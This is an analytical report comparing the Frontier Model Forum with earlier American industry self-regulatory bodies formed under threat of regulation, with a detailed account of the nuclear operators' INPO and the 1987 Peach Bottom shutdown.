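# The Frontier Model Forum compared with earlier industry bodies formed under threat of regulation

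## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what threat was it formed under?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, while legislators in Europe and the United States were debating how to regulate such models. The Forum publishes guidance on safety and security, supports research, and runs a channel for members to warn one another of dangers. Its work is a form of self-regulation in the broad sense, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own firms, with or without government backing.

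American nuclear operators, chemical makers, online advertisers and stockbrokers all formed such bodies under similar pressure in the twentieth century. Some of these bodies still influence what their members do, while others lost that influence once lawmakers turned to other issues. The Forum is young enough that either could happen to it.

### What the Forum does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of what such systems can do, and a frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near that edge. The edge is hard to define because it moves, and the Forum has tried twice. In the founding announcement, as it appears in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken strictly, that covers only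 models that nobody has released yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now uses a looser definition, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months, whether on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company can trail the leaders by most of a year and still count. The Forum chose the wider wording to bring in more firms with something to contribute.

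The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices for frontier safety and security and support the development of standards, to advance the underlying science, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe risks to the public, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In 2023 the founders listed a fourth objective, applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, but the current list omits it.

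Most of the work on best practices happens in what the Forum calls workstreams, standing programmes that bring together specialists from the member firms and outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 describes four:

- AI-Bio deals with models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its expert group meets every two months, and in May 2025 the Forum published a brief on the point at which a model's biological skills call for further testing or stronger safeguards.
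- AI-Cyber covers the use of models in computer attacks, and also in defence against them.
- AI Security treats the models themselves as the target, and develops practices for protecting the systems on which companies train and run them.
- Frontier AI Frameworks concerns frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow if it finds them. The Forum has issued technical reports on how to assess capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

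By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had added a fifth, AI-Nuclear, to the list on its website.

The Forum pursues its scientific mandate largely through the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme funded by the founders and several philanthropies. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with micrographs and photographs, that measures whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. The third mandate, information sharing, took longer to start, and the member firms signed an agreement on it only in March 2025. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 on its framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

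The Forum is a Delaware corporation with tax exemption under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, according to the copy of its first tax return on the website Siviq. That section covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, which promote the common interests of an industry, while charities fall under section 501(c)(3). The Forum is therefore legally a trade association, though it has a public-safety purpose. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

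### The spring and summer of 2023

Governments began pressing the future founders months before the Forum was announced. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to talk about responsible AI. The same four companies later founded the Forum. The meeting appears in the administration's fact sheet of 21 July, which the document archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

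On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He said government intervention would be critical and proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury counted the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency. Licensing would have been a far stricter form of control than anything the Forum later took on.

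The European Union was further along, with a draft law, the AI Act, that the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament backed a revised version by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, they added tailor-made rules for general-purpose AI and for foundation models "like GPT", meaning large models that other companies adapt to many uses. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament still had to settle the text with the Commission and the member states' governments before it could become law. But Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2023), written the week after the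 vote, identified generative AI and foundation models, the founders' main products, as matters that Parliament was plainly trying to address.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary promises to the White House. These included letting outsiders probe their models for weaknesses, protecting unreleased models from theft and publishing reports on what new models could and could not do. The second of the eight, and the important one for the Forum's history, was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards and exchanging information about risks (*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

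Five days later, four of the seven companies announced the Forum. Anthropic's copy of the announcement is dated 26 July (Anthropic, 2023). It gives the same examples of how AI might serve society as the eighth White House commitment (climate change, early detection of cancer and cyber threats), in the same order and almost the same words. The companies had presumably negotiated the commitments with officials, so the wording may have come from either side. Either way, the Forum appears to fulfil a promise that its founders had just made to the government.

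The founding companies announced the Forum before they had settled its charter, governance or funding, which they left to the following months. The Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024.

### Does the label "threat-induced" fit?

A threat-induced body is an industry body founded when legislation, regulation or prosecution appeared likely, at least partly to prevent or shape it. There is much better evidence that such action appeared likely than that the founders intended to prevent or shape it.

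Regulation appeared likely, more so in Europe than in the United States. A specific text had just passed in Europe with a very large majority, while no bill was near passage in Washington. Fortune (2023), reporting on Altman's hearing, saw "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules of the European kind. Two months later, the law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) told clients that binding American requirements would take time, whether they came as executive orders, regulations or statutes. Still, the administration was drafting an executive order, had said it would pursue legislation, and described the July promises as only a first step towards binding obligations. A prudent company would have expected some rules from somewhere, without knowing how strict they would be.

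The Forum's purpose is harder to establish, though its founders gave public-spirited reasons for forming it. They wrote that governments and industry agreed on the need for "appropriate guardrails", that safety standards and evaluations needed more work, and that the Forum would be one way to do that work. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said that realising the benefits of advanced AI "requires oversight and governance", and Altman had asked for a licensing agency two months earlier. These statements do not sound like an industry trying to avoid government regulation.

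Some journalists at the time were less charitable. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Maggie Harrison Dupré described the Forum as an attempt at self-regulation by for-profit companies with a financial incentive to ship products. She judged it "mostly symbolic" because it had no government power to enforce its rules through fines or prosecution, and she warned readers against treating it as a replacement for industry-wide law. In Fortune, Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be…* (2023) described the Forum as a trade organization trying to write the new rules, perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". A trade-press notice in Information Today, *The Frontier Model Forum espouses safe and responsible development of AI models*, presented it more neutrally as a response to growing calls for regulation.

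The harshest version of the criticism is that the companies meant the Forum to forestall regulation by persuading governments to leave the matter to industry. No direct evidence for that, such as an internal memo or a founder's admission, has come to light. The public record mildly suggests otherwise, since the White House and the companies agreed in writing that the July promises would stay in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues arrived, which makes voluntary action a stopgap. Confino's reading, that the Forum existed to shape regulation, is much easier to support. The founders offered to "support and feed into" the work of the G7, the OECD and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, and if a body writes the first detailed guidance on testing frontier models, there is a fair chance that regulators will borrow it. The Frontier Model Forum denies lobbying in the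 narrow sense, though its members can lobby for themselves. In its first tax return, it answered yes to a question about whether its lobbying was in-house only, an answer that the form reserves for spending of $2,000 or less.

The founders' requests for regulation don't settle the question either. A large company with lawyers and a safety team can comply with a licensing regime more easily than a newcomer can, so an established firm can sincerely favour one and also profit from it. A company also risks little by asking for a law when the legislature is not about to pass one. Altman, moreover, spoke only for OpenAI and not for the other three founding companies.

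The dates show that the founders knew regulation was under consideration, had just promised the White House a body of this kind, and announced the Forum before it had a charter, which suggests that political events determined the timing. The dates cannot show what the four companies would have done if no government had taken an interest. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, alarmed legislators. It also set off a race that gave the companies their own reasons to share information about dangerous capabilities, since a disaster at one firm would damage them all. ChatGPT's success could therefore have produced both the threat of regulation and the Forum at about the same time, without either leading to the other.

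"Threat-induced" therefore fits the Forum in its weaker sense, as a body founded when rules looked likely and partly to influence them. But companies also founded it at the government's request, and a firm that joins a body because officials asked may stay only as long as they keep asking. Members' motives are easier to judge from what they do after the pressure lifts than from what they said at the launch.

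### The earlier bodies

This report compares the Forum with four American cases. Electric utilities with nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The chemical makers' trade association adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Online advertising companies formed the Network Advertising Initiative at the end of the 1990s, while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was considering whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. Securities brokers and dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers in 1939 under a law that let them police their own trade, while a federal agency supervised them and was ready to regulate them directly.

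All four earlier bodies were formed under threat of regulation, as the Forum was, and this is the feature that most needs explaining. Only some of them bound their members, so comparing them lets us ask why. Scholars and government agencies have followed all four for decades, so the record does not depend on the bodies' own publicity.

Choosing cases after learning how they ended makes it possible to select them to fit a conclusion. A sceptic about self-regulation would dwell on online privacy, while an optimist could replace it with the American video-game makers, who founded a ratings board in 1994 after Senate hearings on violent games and still run it. The sample is also skewed because researchers write about striking successes and failures and tend to neglect bodies with unremarkable records. All four cases are American, and two followed a disaster, whereas the Forum's founders were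 responding to harms that were still mostly forecasts. Four cases are too few to yield a success rate. They are better evidence about what consequences a nuclear operator or a broker faced for breaking the rules, who imposed them, and whether anyone is in a position to do the same to an AI company.

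## Why do industries regulate themselves under threat, and what makes the arrangement last?

Rival companies seldom agree to spend money that no law requires them to spend. When they do so under threat of regulation, economists have a simple explanation: the voluntary effort costs less than the law it helps to avoid. This explains the founding of such bodies well, but it doesn't explain as well why some of them last for decades after legislators have moved to other subjects. Explaining that requires looking at what else firms gain from membership and what happens to those that break the rules.

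### Paying to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat politics as a market that the public can enter. People who live near a polluting plant have to organise, raise money and lobby before they can get a law, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend. Firms can discourage them by cleaning up somewhat in advance, which leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been, so that a law would add too little to be worth lobbying for. A company in an ordinary market similarly deters a competitor by making entry less profitable, for instance by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if the competitor entered.

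To test this, the three economists looked at releases of toxic chemicals. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a proxy, and found that firms cut their releases as membership rose. But members of these groups may also sue or boycott companies, and firms may have been responding to that.

Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing if firms do nothing. Their expected cost is $60 million. If they spend $20 million on a voluntary programme, the chance drops to 20%, so the expected cost of the law falls to $20 million. Including the programme, their total expected cost is $40 million, which is $20 million less than if they do nothing, so they set up the programme.

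Now suppose an election changes the legislature, and the chance of a law falls to 15% even if firms do nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 15. The programme costs 20, which is more than it could save even if it removed the risk entirely, so firms stop it even though the hazard that worried people is as large as before.

Membership might also bring firms a private benefit worth 25, such as cheaper insurance or good technical advice, whatever happens in the legislature. Then, even if the programme no longer affected the chance of a law, members would pay 20, receive 25 and face an expected cost of 15 from the law. Their net cost would be 10, compared with 15 for doing nothing, so they would continue the programme.

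Firms in this example respond to how much their effort lowers the chance of a law, not to how high that chance is, so a very strong threat can discourage voluntary effort too. If the law were 95% likely and a programme could only bring that down to 90%, firms would spend 20 to save 5. They would do better to work on the law's contents. If taking part in the drafting cut the law's cost from 100 to 70, they would save 28.5 on average. By mid-2023 some European law on foundation models looked likely whatever the AI companies did, so in Europe the founders of the Frontier Model Forum probably had more to gain from shaping the rules than from trying to prevent them.

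The example assumes that everyone knows what would happen if the firms did nothing. In practice, people see only how likely a law is with the programme in place. If the threat looks small, politicians may have lost interest, or the programme may be satisfying them, in which case abandoning it would bring the threat back. Firms can't tell which is true either, so a cautious one might keep paying its dues for a while. It is also easier to keep a body than to create one, since the members have already hired the staff and argued over the rules. Neither reason seems strong enough to keep a body going for thirty years.

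### Six firms and one bill

The example so far treats the industry as a single company. Splitting the same figures among six equal firms creates a free-rider problem, because a firm can benefit from the absence of regulation without contributing to the programme. Each firm would bear 16.7 of the law's cost and 3.3 of the programme's. Each firm's total expected cost is 6.7 if all six contribute and 10 if none does, so all six would rather have the programme.

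But if each contribution lowers the chance of a law by the same amount, about 6.7 percentage points, a firm that contributes spends 3.3 and cuts its own expected cost by only 1.1, because the other five firms get the rest of the benefit. When the other five contribute, the firm's total expected cost is 4.4 if it stays out and 6.7 if it joins them. Every firm has the same incentive to stay out, so on these numbers nobody contributes.

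Small groups sometimes escape the problem because each firm can see that the programme would collapse without it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some firms take part as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or public retaliation that would follow a collapse. In the six-firm example, four firms could pay for the whole programme at 5 each. Each would then face a total of 8.3, still less than 10, while the other two would pay nothing and face 3.3. This arrangement is unfair, but it can last because none of the four would leave if leaving meant the end of the programme.

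Lenox and Andrew King found something similar among American chemical makers, where enough firms kept a joint programme going even though each would have gained by dropping out. The firms that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and Lenox suspects that people outside the industry did not much mind their absence. A single absence matters more in an industry with a handful of very large firms, where one firm may account for a sixth of the problem.

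A private benefit also solves the free-rider problem if the body can withhold it from non-members. If six members share the benefit of 25, each gets 4.2 for contributing 3.3, so a firm would join whatever the others did. But a body can't withhold the main benefit of a successful pre-emption campaign, because non-members also avoid the law that never passes.

### When one firm's accident harms the rest

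A careful firm has another reason to care how its rivals behave. In 2002 King, Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that the companies in an industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and no single user controls, such as a fishing ground. It tends to suffer because each user takes the full gain from overuse but bears only part of the loss. An industry's good name can work the same way. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that the commons exists when people judge one firm by what another has done.

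When outsiders penalise a whole industry for harm done by some of its firms, it is often because they cannot tell the firms apart. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Activists may also lack the means to compare firms, or may pick the most famous one. Protesters singled out Nike and Starbucks over conditions at their suppliers, though conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better.

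A firm can also benefit from a competitor's misfortune. *Banks' Reputation Commons* cites a study of American brewing which found that when one state banned alcohol, the number of breweries rose in neighbouring states. But once too many of a state's neighbours had passed bans, the number of breweries in that state fell, because the trade itself had begun to look illegitimate. Whether a firm gains or loses from a rival's trouble therefore depends on whether people blame the rival or the whole industry.

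Barnett and King measured how accidents at one American chemical company affected the share prices of others. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed somebody, and compared how the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations moved over the next five days with how they would otherwise have been expected to move. Before the Bhopal leak in December 1984, an average accident took about 0.3% off the shares of other companies in the same line of business. From then until 1989 it took off about 1.1%, because Bhopal had made smaller accidents at any company more costly for the whole industry. After the industry introduced its safety code, Responsible Care, the effect was negligible, though the code may not have been the reason.

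It is less certain how much of the fall the code caused. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, which leaves little earlier data for comparison. Barnett and King checked whether the fall came from investors forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it. But American plants also began reporting their toxic releases to the government in 1987, which gave investors new information about the industry at roughly the same time as the code.

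With the code in place, accidents at member firms did less harm to other companies, whether or not those companies were members. Members had therefore paid for a benefit that free riders also received. This finding is sturdier because it held up when the two researchers controlled for the year of each accident.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the case of European chlorine producers, treats the reputation of many industries as a "weak link" good, one that depends on the worst contributor and not on the total. The usual example is a sea wall, which lets water in at its lowest stretch. If reputation works like this, the most careful firm gains nothing by spending another million on its own safety, but might gain a lot by spending it on the least careful firm's. American nuclear operators reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island.

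### Joining and complying

A firm can join an industry body and then ignore its rules. Lenox worries about two forms of this problem, both familiar from insurance. Companies with bad records may be especially keen to join because membership offers them protection, for instance as evidence in court that they took reasonable care. Any member may also take less care once it has that protection. Lenox found signs of both problems among the chemical makers, whose code at the time had no outside inspection and no history of expulsions.

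Industry bodies have limited power to punish members that break the rules. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes, but a company cannot lawfully do that to a competitor. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also makes joint boycotts and fines legally risky. A member can also resign. In the six-firm example, each firm gets a benefit of 4.2 from membership at a cost of 3.3, a net gain of a little under 1. If the threat of a law has gone and the body tries to fine a member more than that, the member does better to leave.

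Because members can leave, a voluntary body can impose no penalty larger than the value of belonging to it. Heavier penalties work only if members would lose more by leaving, which usually requires an outside enforcer, such as an insurer, a large customer or a regulator, that treats former members worse.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that customers acted as outside enforcers for firms in China certified under international management standards. The firms had all met the same formal requirement, but they chose how thoroughly to comply, partly according to how closely their customers monitored them and what punishment they expected from those customers.

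Gunningham and Rees (1997) are more hopeful in *Industry self-regulation*, arguing that self-regulation can be an effective and efficient form of control in at least some settings. They complain that economists, who study individual choices more than group behaviour, have largely ignored it, and that regulatory theorists have dismissed it too early.

Gunningham and Rees examine those settings from five angles, which can be read as conditions for success. An institution has to mediate between the individual company and the state. The industry needs what they call an industrial morality, a shared sense of how a decent firm in the trade behaves. Companies have to build responsibility into jobs and routines, so that it does not depend on one manager's goodwill. The body also has to face outside pressure that it must answer, and government and third parties need a role.

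The dispute with Lenox is about how much the internal conditions can achieve by themselves. People care what their peers think, and an engineer may take a colleague's criticism more seriously than a fine that the company pays. Lenox accepts that other scholars have described such pressure, but he doubts that it is enough. In the early 1990s the chemical makers had a common code and plenty of contact, but he and King found no evidence that members cut their toxic emissions faster than other firms did. This evidence covers only one industry in one decade, but it suggests that norms need other support.

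Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how the legal environment affected whether facilities that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

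The result about explicit threats is awkward for any body founded under pressure. A likely explanation is that a firm in trouble will sign whatever ends the trouble, while a firm that volunteers has usually already decided to do the work. If so, threats are effective at getting firms to sign, but routine inspection does more to change their conduct.

The study is a limited guide to industry bodies, though. The facilities promised to obey an existing law, and inspectors could visit them. They were not writing new rules with their competitors, and the threat of a sanction against one plant differs from the threat of a new statute for everybody. Where no law yet covers a hazard, there may be no inspector to monitor companies.

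### Do voluntary codes delay better law?

Many critics of voluntary codes accept the pre-emption model but object to what it implies. If firms spend 20 to avoid a law that would have cost them 100, the public may have lost four-fifths of the effort the law would have required. According to *The role of self-regulation*, an article in the environmental trade publication edie, reviewers of such schemes commonly suspect that the targets are softer than a regulator would have set and that the industry has captured policymaking.

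Innes and Sam (2008) list further motives for voluntary pollution cuts that have little to do with a cleaner environment, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and reducing inspections. Fewer inspections are a loss if the voluntary effort is only for show. Even Lyon, who helped build the pre-emption model, writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that a sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection looks strange and perhaps suspicious.

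One reasonable reply is that what a law costs firms is a poor measure of what it does for the public, since a clumsy law can be expensive and achieve little. Another is that, in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the public can still campaign for a law but chooses not to because the voluntary effort has left too little to gain. Both sides can benefit, because firms avoid the law and the public avoids the cost of a campaign. But this defence depends on people knowing whether firms are doing what they promised. If they can't tell, they may give up a law and get nothing in return.

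A better law may not have been available, although the critics also assume that one was. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers schemes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. He shows that these may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has already ruled out a pollution tax. In such cases the voluntary scheme results from the lack of a law and does not cause it. Some firms may even want the stricter law. Innes and Sam list among firms' motives the hope that voluntary action will lead to tighter standards that hurt competitors more.

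The charge that an industry regulated itself to delay a law is therefore most convincing when a bill had the votes to pass and there was no way to check whether the industry kept its promise. By that test, the Forum had more to delay in Europe than in the United States in July 2023, although it could still have made Congress less willing to pass a law later.

### Lasting and working

A body is durable if it still operates, and still influences its members' conduct, after the threat that produced it has passed. It is effective if its members behave more safely than they would have without it. A body can have one quality without the other. For example, it would be effective but not durable if its members kept a safety pledge while a bill was pending and dropped it as soon as the bill failed.

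The opposite case is more common in the literature. Barnett and King point out that studies of several prominent programmes found no reduction in members' harmful practices, but did find that the industry benefited. They suggest this can happen because a body can lobby for all its members, pay for advertising, give neighbours tours of the plant and quickly put out reassuring information after an accident. Firms will pay for these services as long as they find them useful. If the body also gets them to hold meetings and fill in forms that make little difference to safety, it will count as durable under a generous reading of "influence".

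This complicates the invented example, where a private benefit of 25 kept the effort going after the threat had faded. That benefit might be an insurance discount for firms that pass an inspection, which members must behave well to get. Or it might be a logo and a seat in useful meetings, which members get however they behave. Either benefit would keep the body going, but only the discount gives members a continuing reason to be careful.

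### A yardstick

Five features let us compare bodies as different as a nuclear inspectorate and an association of AI companies. The descriptions below give the two extremes of each feature, and most bodies fall between them.

| Feature | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Some of the riskiest firms stay outside, and anyone can leave at no cost. | Nearly every firm whose failure would hurt the others belongs, and leaving is expensive. |
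| Funding | A few large members supply the money and can withdraw it when they are displeased. | Every member must pay under a fixed rule, and none can cut the budget in response to an unwelcome finding. |
| Independence | Employees of the member firms control the board, and the staff need their approval to criticise a member. | People from outside the industry hold real power, or the staff can judge a member without its consent. |
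| Information sharing | Members choose what to disclose, and nobody checks it. | Members must report accidents and near misses, somebody verifies the reports, and outsiders learn enough to judge the results. |
| Enforcement | The body has no sanctions, or a firm can escape them by resigning. | The body penalises violations, and an outside enforcer makes the penalty costly. |

Membership in an industry body is hard to judge because it can serve two conflicting purposes. It can show outsiders that a firm is safe, but only under Barnett and King's conditions: joining must be too burdensome for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones, a credible party (usually an outside auditor) must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually. A body that meets those conditions keeps the worst firms out. But if the industry's reputation depends on its weakest member,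 those are the firms the body most needs to bring in. Some bodies avoid this conflict by admitting every firm and then ranking them, though this leads to quarrels over the ranking.

Funding and independence matter because a body that relies on voluntary dues risks losing income whenever it disciplines a member. Lenox notes that trade associations depend on their members' support to survive, and that many exist mainly to lobby for them. An association may not be good at both lobbying for its members and policing them.

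Johnston, in a working paper published by Harvard's Kennedy School, observes that all companies have the same incentive to hide bad news and exaggerate good news. Hiring a private certifier doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to vouch for the certifier. Johnston also asks what part legal liability for false statements should play. Secrecy can be useful too. An engineer will describe a near miss more frankly to colleagues at other firms than to a newspaper, so a body that publishes everything may learn less. The strong form in the table requires verified reporting inside the body and results that outsiders can judge, which leaves room for some confidentiality.

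Even if a body scores high on all five features, proving that it is effective takes evidence about conduct, preferably a comparison of members with similar firms outside, or of the same firms before and after they joined. The features also don't fully explain why a body lasts, since members can dismantle a strong one if they have no reason to keep it. The comparison therefore also needs to cover what a member would lose by leaving if the prospect of new law disappeared.

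## How did nuclear operators create a body that could discipline its members?

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects and grades each plant. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs. INPO cannot fine a member or close a reactor, but its grades matter because others can impose financial costs on a member that gets a bad one.

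### Why every operator joined

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Some of its advice was for the companies rather than the government. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Zack Pate, then INPO's president, cites the commission's view that obeying government rules could not by itself guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. So INPO, like the Forum, began with an official request.

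Accounts differ on whether the utilities waited for that request. *Our history*, a page on INPO's origins, dates its formal establishment to December 1979 and describes it as a response to the commission. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report. Both could be true if the utilities incorporated INPO during the inquiry and opened it afterwards, in which case they acted on what they expected the commission to say.

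No law required utilities to join INPO. According to Reliabilityweb, chief executives saw that they could deal with regulators and problems at their plants better together than alone. The shared-reputation problem was also unusually severe for them. INPO rests on the premise that one accident could sink every nuclear company, Camacho explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, expresses the same idea. According to the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream Public Media (2002), the industry also policed itself to head off tighter federal regulation.

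A utility that refused to join would have saved its dues, but it would probably have had to explain its refusal to its regulator and its insurer, because a presidential commission had called for industry standards and nearly all its competitors had joined.

### How INPO grades a plant

INPO regularly inspects each site with a team of about 20, including full-time inspectors and "peer evaluators" who do similar work at other plants, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

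Papers that John Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, sent to the federal regulator describe an inspection of his company's Peach Bottom plant in December 1985. The INPO evaluators worked from written objectives, one of which was that managers should monitor the station's activities and use what they learned to improve it. On that objective, an evaluator wrote that managers and supervisors took too little part in day-to-day coaching of staff, noted a related finding from the year before, and recommended that they spend more time watching operations and maintenance. The team then presented its findings to the company's two top executives at an exit meeting.

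INPO also gives the plant an overall grade. In the 1980s the lowest was 5, which INPO labelled "marginal". After a poor grade, INPO sent a small team back for a "progress check" and scheduled the next full evaluation early.

INPO does not make the grades public but announces them at a conference of utility chief executives, so an executive whose plant has done badly hears it in front of peers who know what the grade means. That executive can also hire more staff or replace a plant manager. Rees calls this kind of control communitarian regulation and considers it a surprising success. This control depends on the "industrial morality" that he and Gunningham later listed among the conditions for self-regulation, because embarrassment only works on people who accept the standard.

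INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (Buckley, 1992), a federal appeals court judgment, describes a network through which INPO collects reports of significant events, analyses them and distributes the results to its members. The reports require candid comments from plant employees, including about their own mistakes.

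The grades also go to an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is a mutual owned by the utilities it insures, so a claim from one badly run plant costs the others money. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company told INPO to do so in November 1984. A utility that quit INPO would have had no new evaluations to give NEIL. Camacho reports that insurers still consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

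The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, stands behind this system. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO, which the industry funds, can be more intrusive than the government partly because its members let it in. Keeping the findings private may also help.

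### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The papers that Austin forwarded included a letter of 11 January 1988 from Pate to the company's directors, reviewing INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom since its fourth evaluation of the plant, in December 1984. The evaluators had reported declining performance. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and thought the management so defensive at the exit meeting that he followed up with a special letter. In April 1986 he met Everett and Austin privately about an error with the control rods the month before. Other plants had already had similar errors, and INPO had apparently shared the lessons through its network, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them, and INPO could not force a member to do so.

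That autumn INPO raised the grade to 4. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), an inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep on duty in June 1985, and by June 1986 the agency had proposed or issued four fines over errors by the plant's staff. The NRC's chairman went to see Everett in November 1986. For about two years, INPO and the NRC had been giving the same executives much the same warning, with little effect.

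The decisive information came from outsiders working at the plant. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. They saw operators sleeping and told the company's management. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to stay shut down on 31 March 1987. Witnesses the company later interviewed described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and one recalled a time when everybody in the control room was asleep.

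Philadelphia Electric still needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 it submitted a recovery plan that mostly blamed the plant. INPO had assembled a five-person industry panel to advise the company, and both the panel and Pate argued that the trouble came from head office. In September the company's managers told the NRC's commissioners that it did not, and the commissioners did not believe them. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 that month. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see its interviews with staff. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know" the facts, and the company gave way, although INPO had no legal means of compelling it.

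In his January letter, Pate told the directors that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody at head office had been held to account. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant and the NRC's leaders.

Austin resigned on 3 February, after the letter became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, but the NRC's safety evaluation dates his departure to March. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced that Everett would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting on 13 April but stay on the board and chair its executive committee. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988) records that a neighbouring utility lent Philadelphia Electric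 a senior nuclear executive, Corbin McNeill, to run the restart. The company soon hired him outright. In April the new managers submitted a revised plan that adopted some of INPO's recommendations. The NRC accepted it in October 1988, nineteen months after the shutdown.

### Who applied the pressure?

Most of the financial pressure came from the NRC. The company put the cost of the shutdown at $58 million for 1987 alone. The fine that followed in August 1988 was the NRC's largest ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), but at $1.25 million it was about 2% of the shutdown's 1987 cost. The NRC also controlled the restart, so it could reject a plan as often as it liked.

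Two public offices objected when the company tried to recover the extra cost of replacement electricity through its rates, and their objections could leave shareholders to pay it (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). In late January 1988, Pennsylvania's governor petitioned the NRC for public hearings on the company's management.

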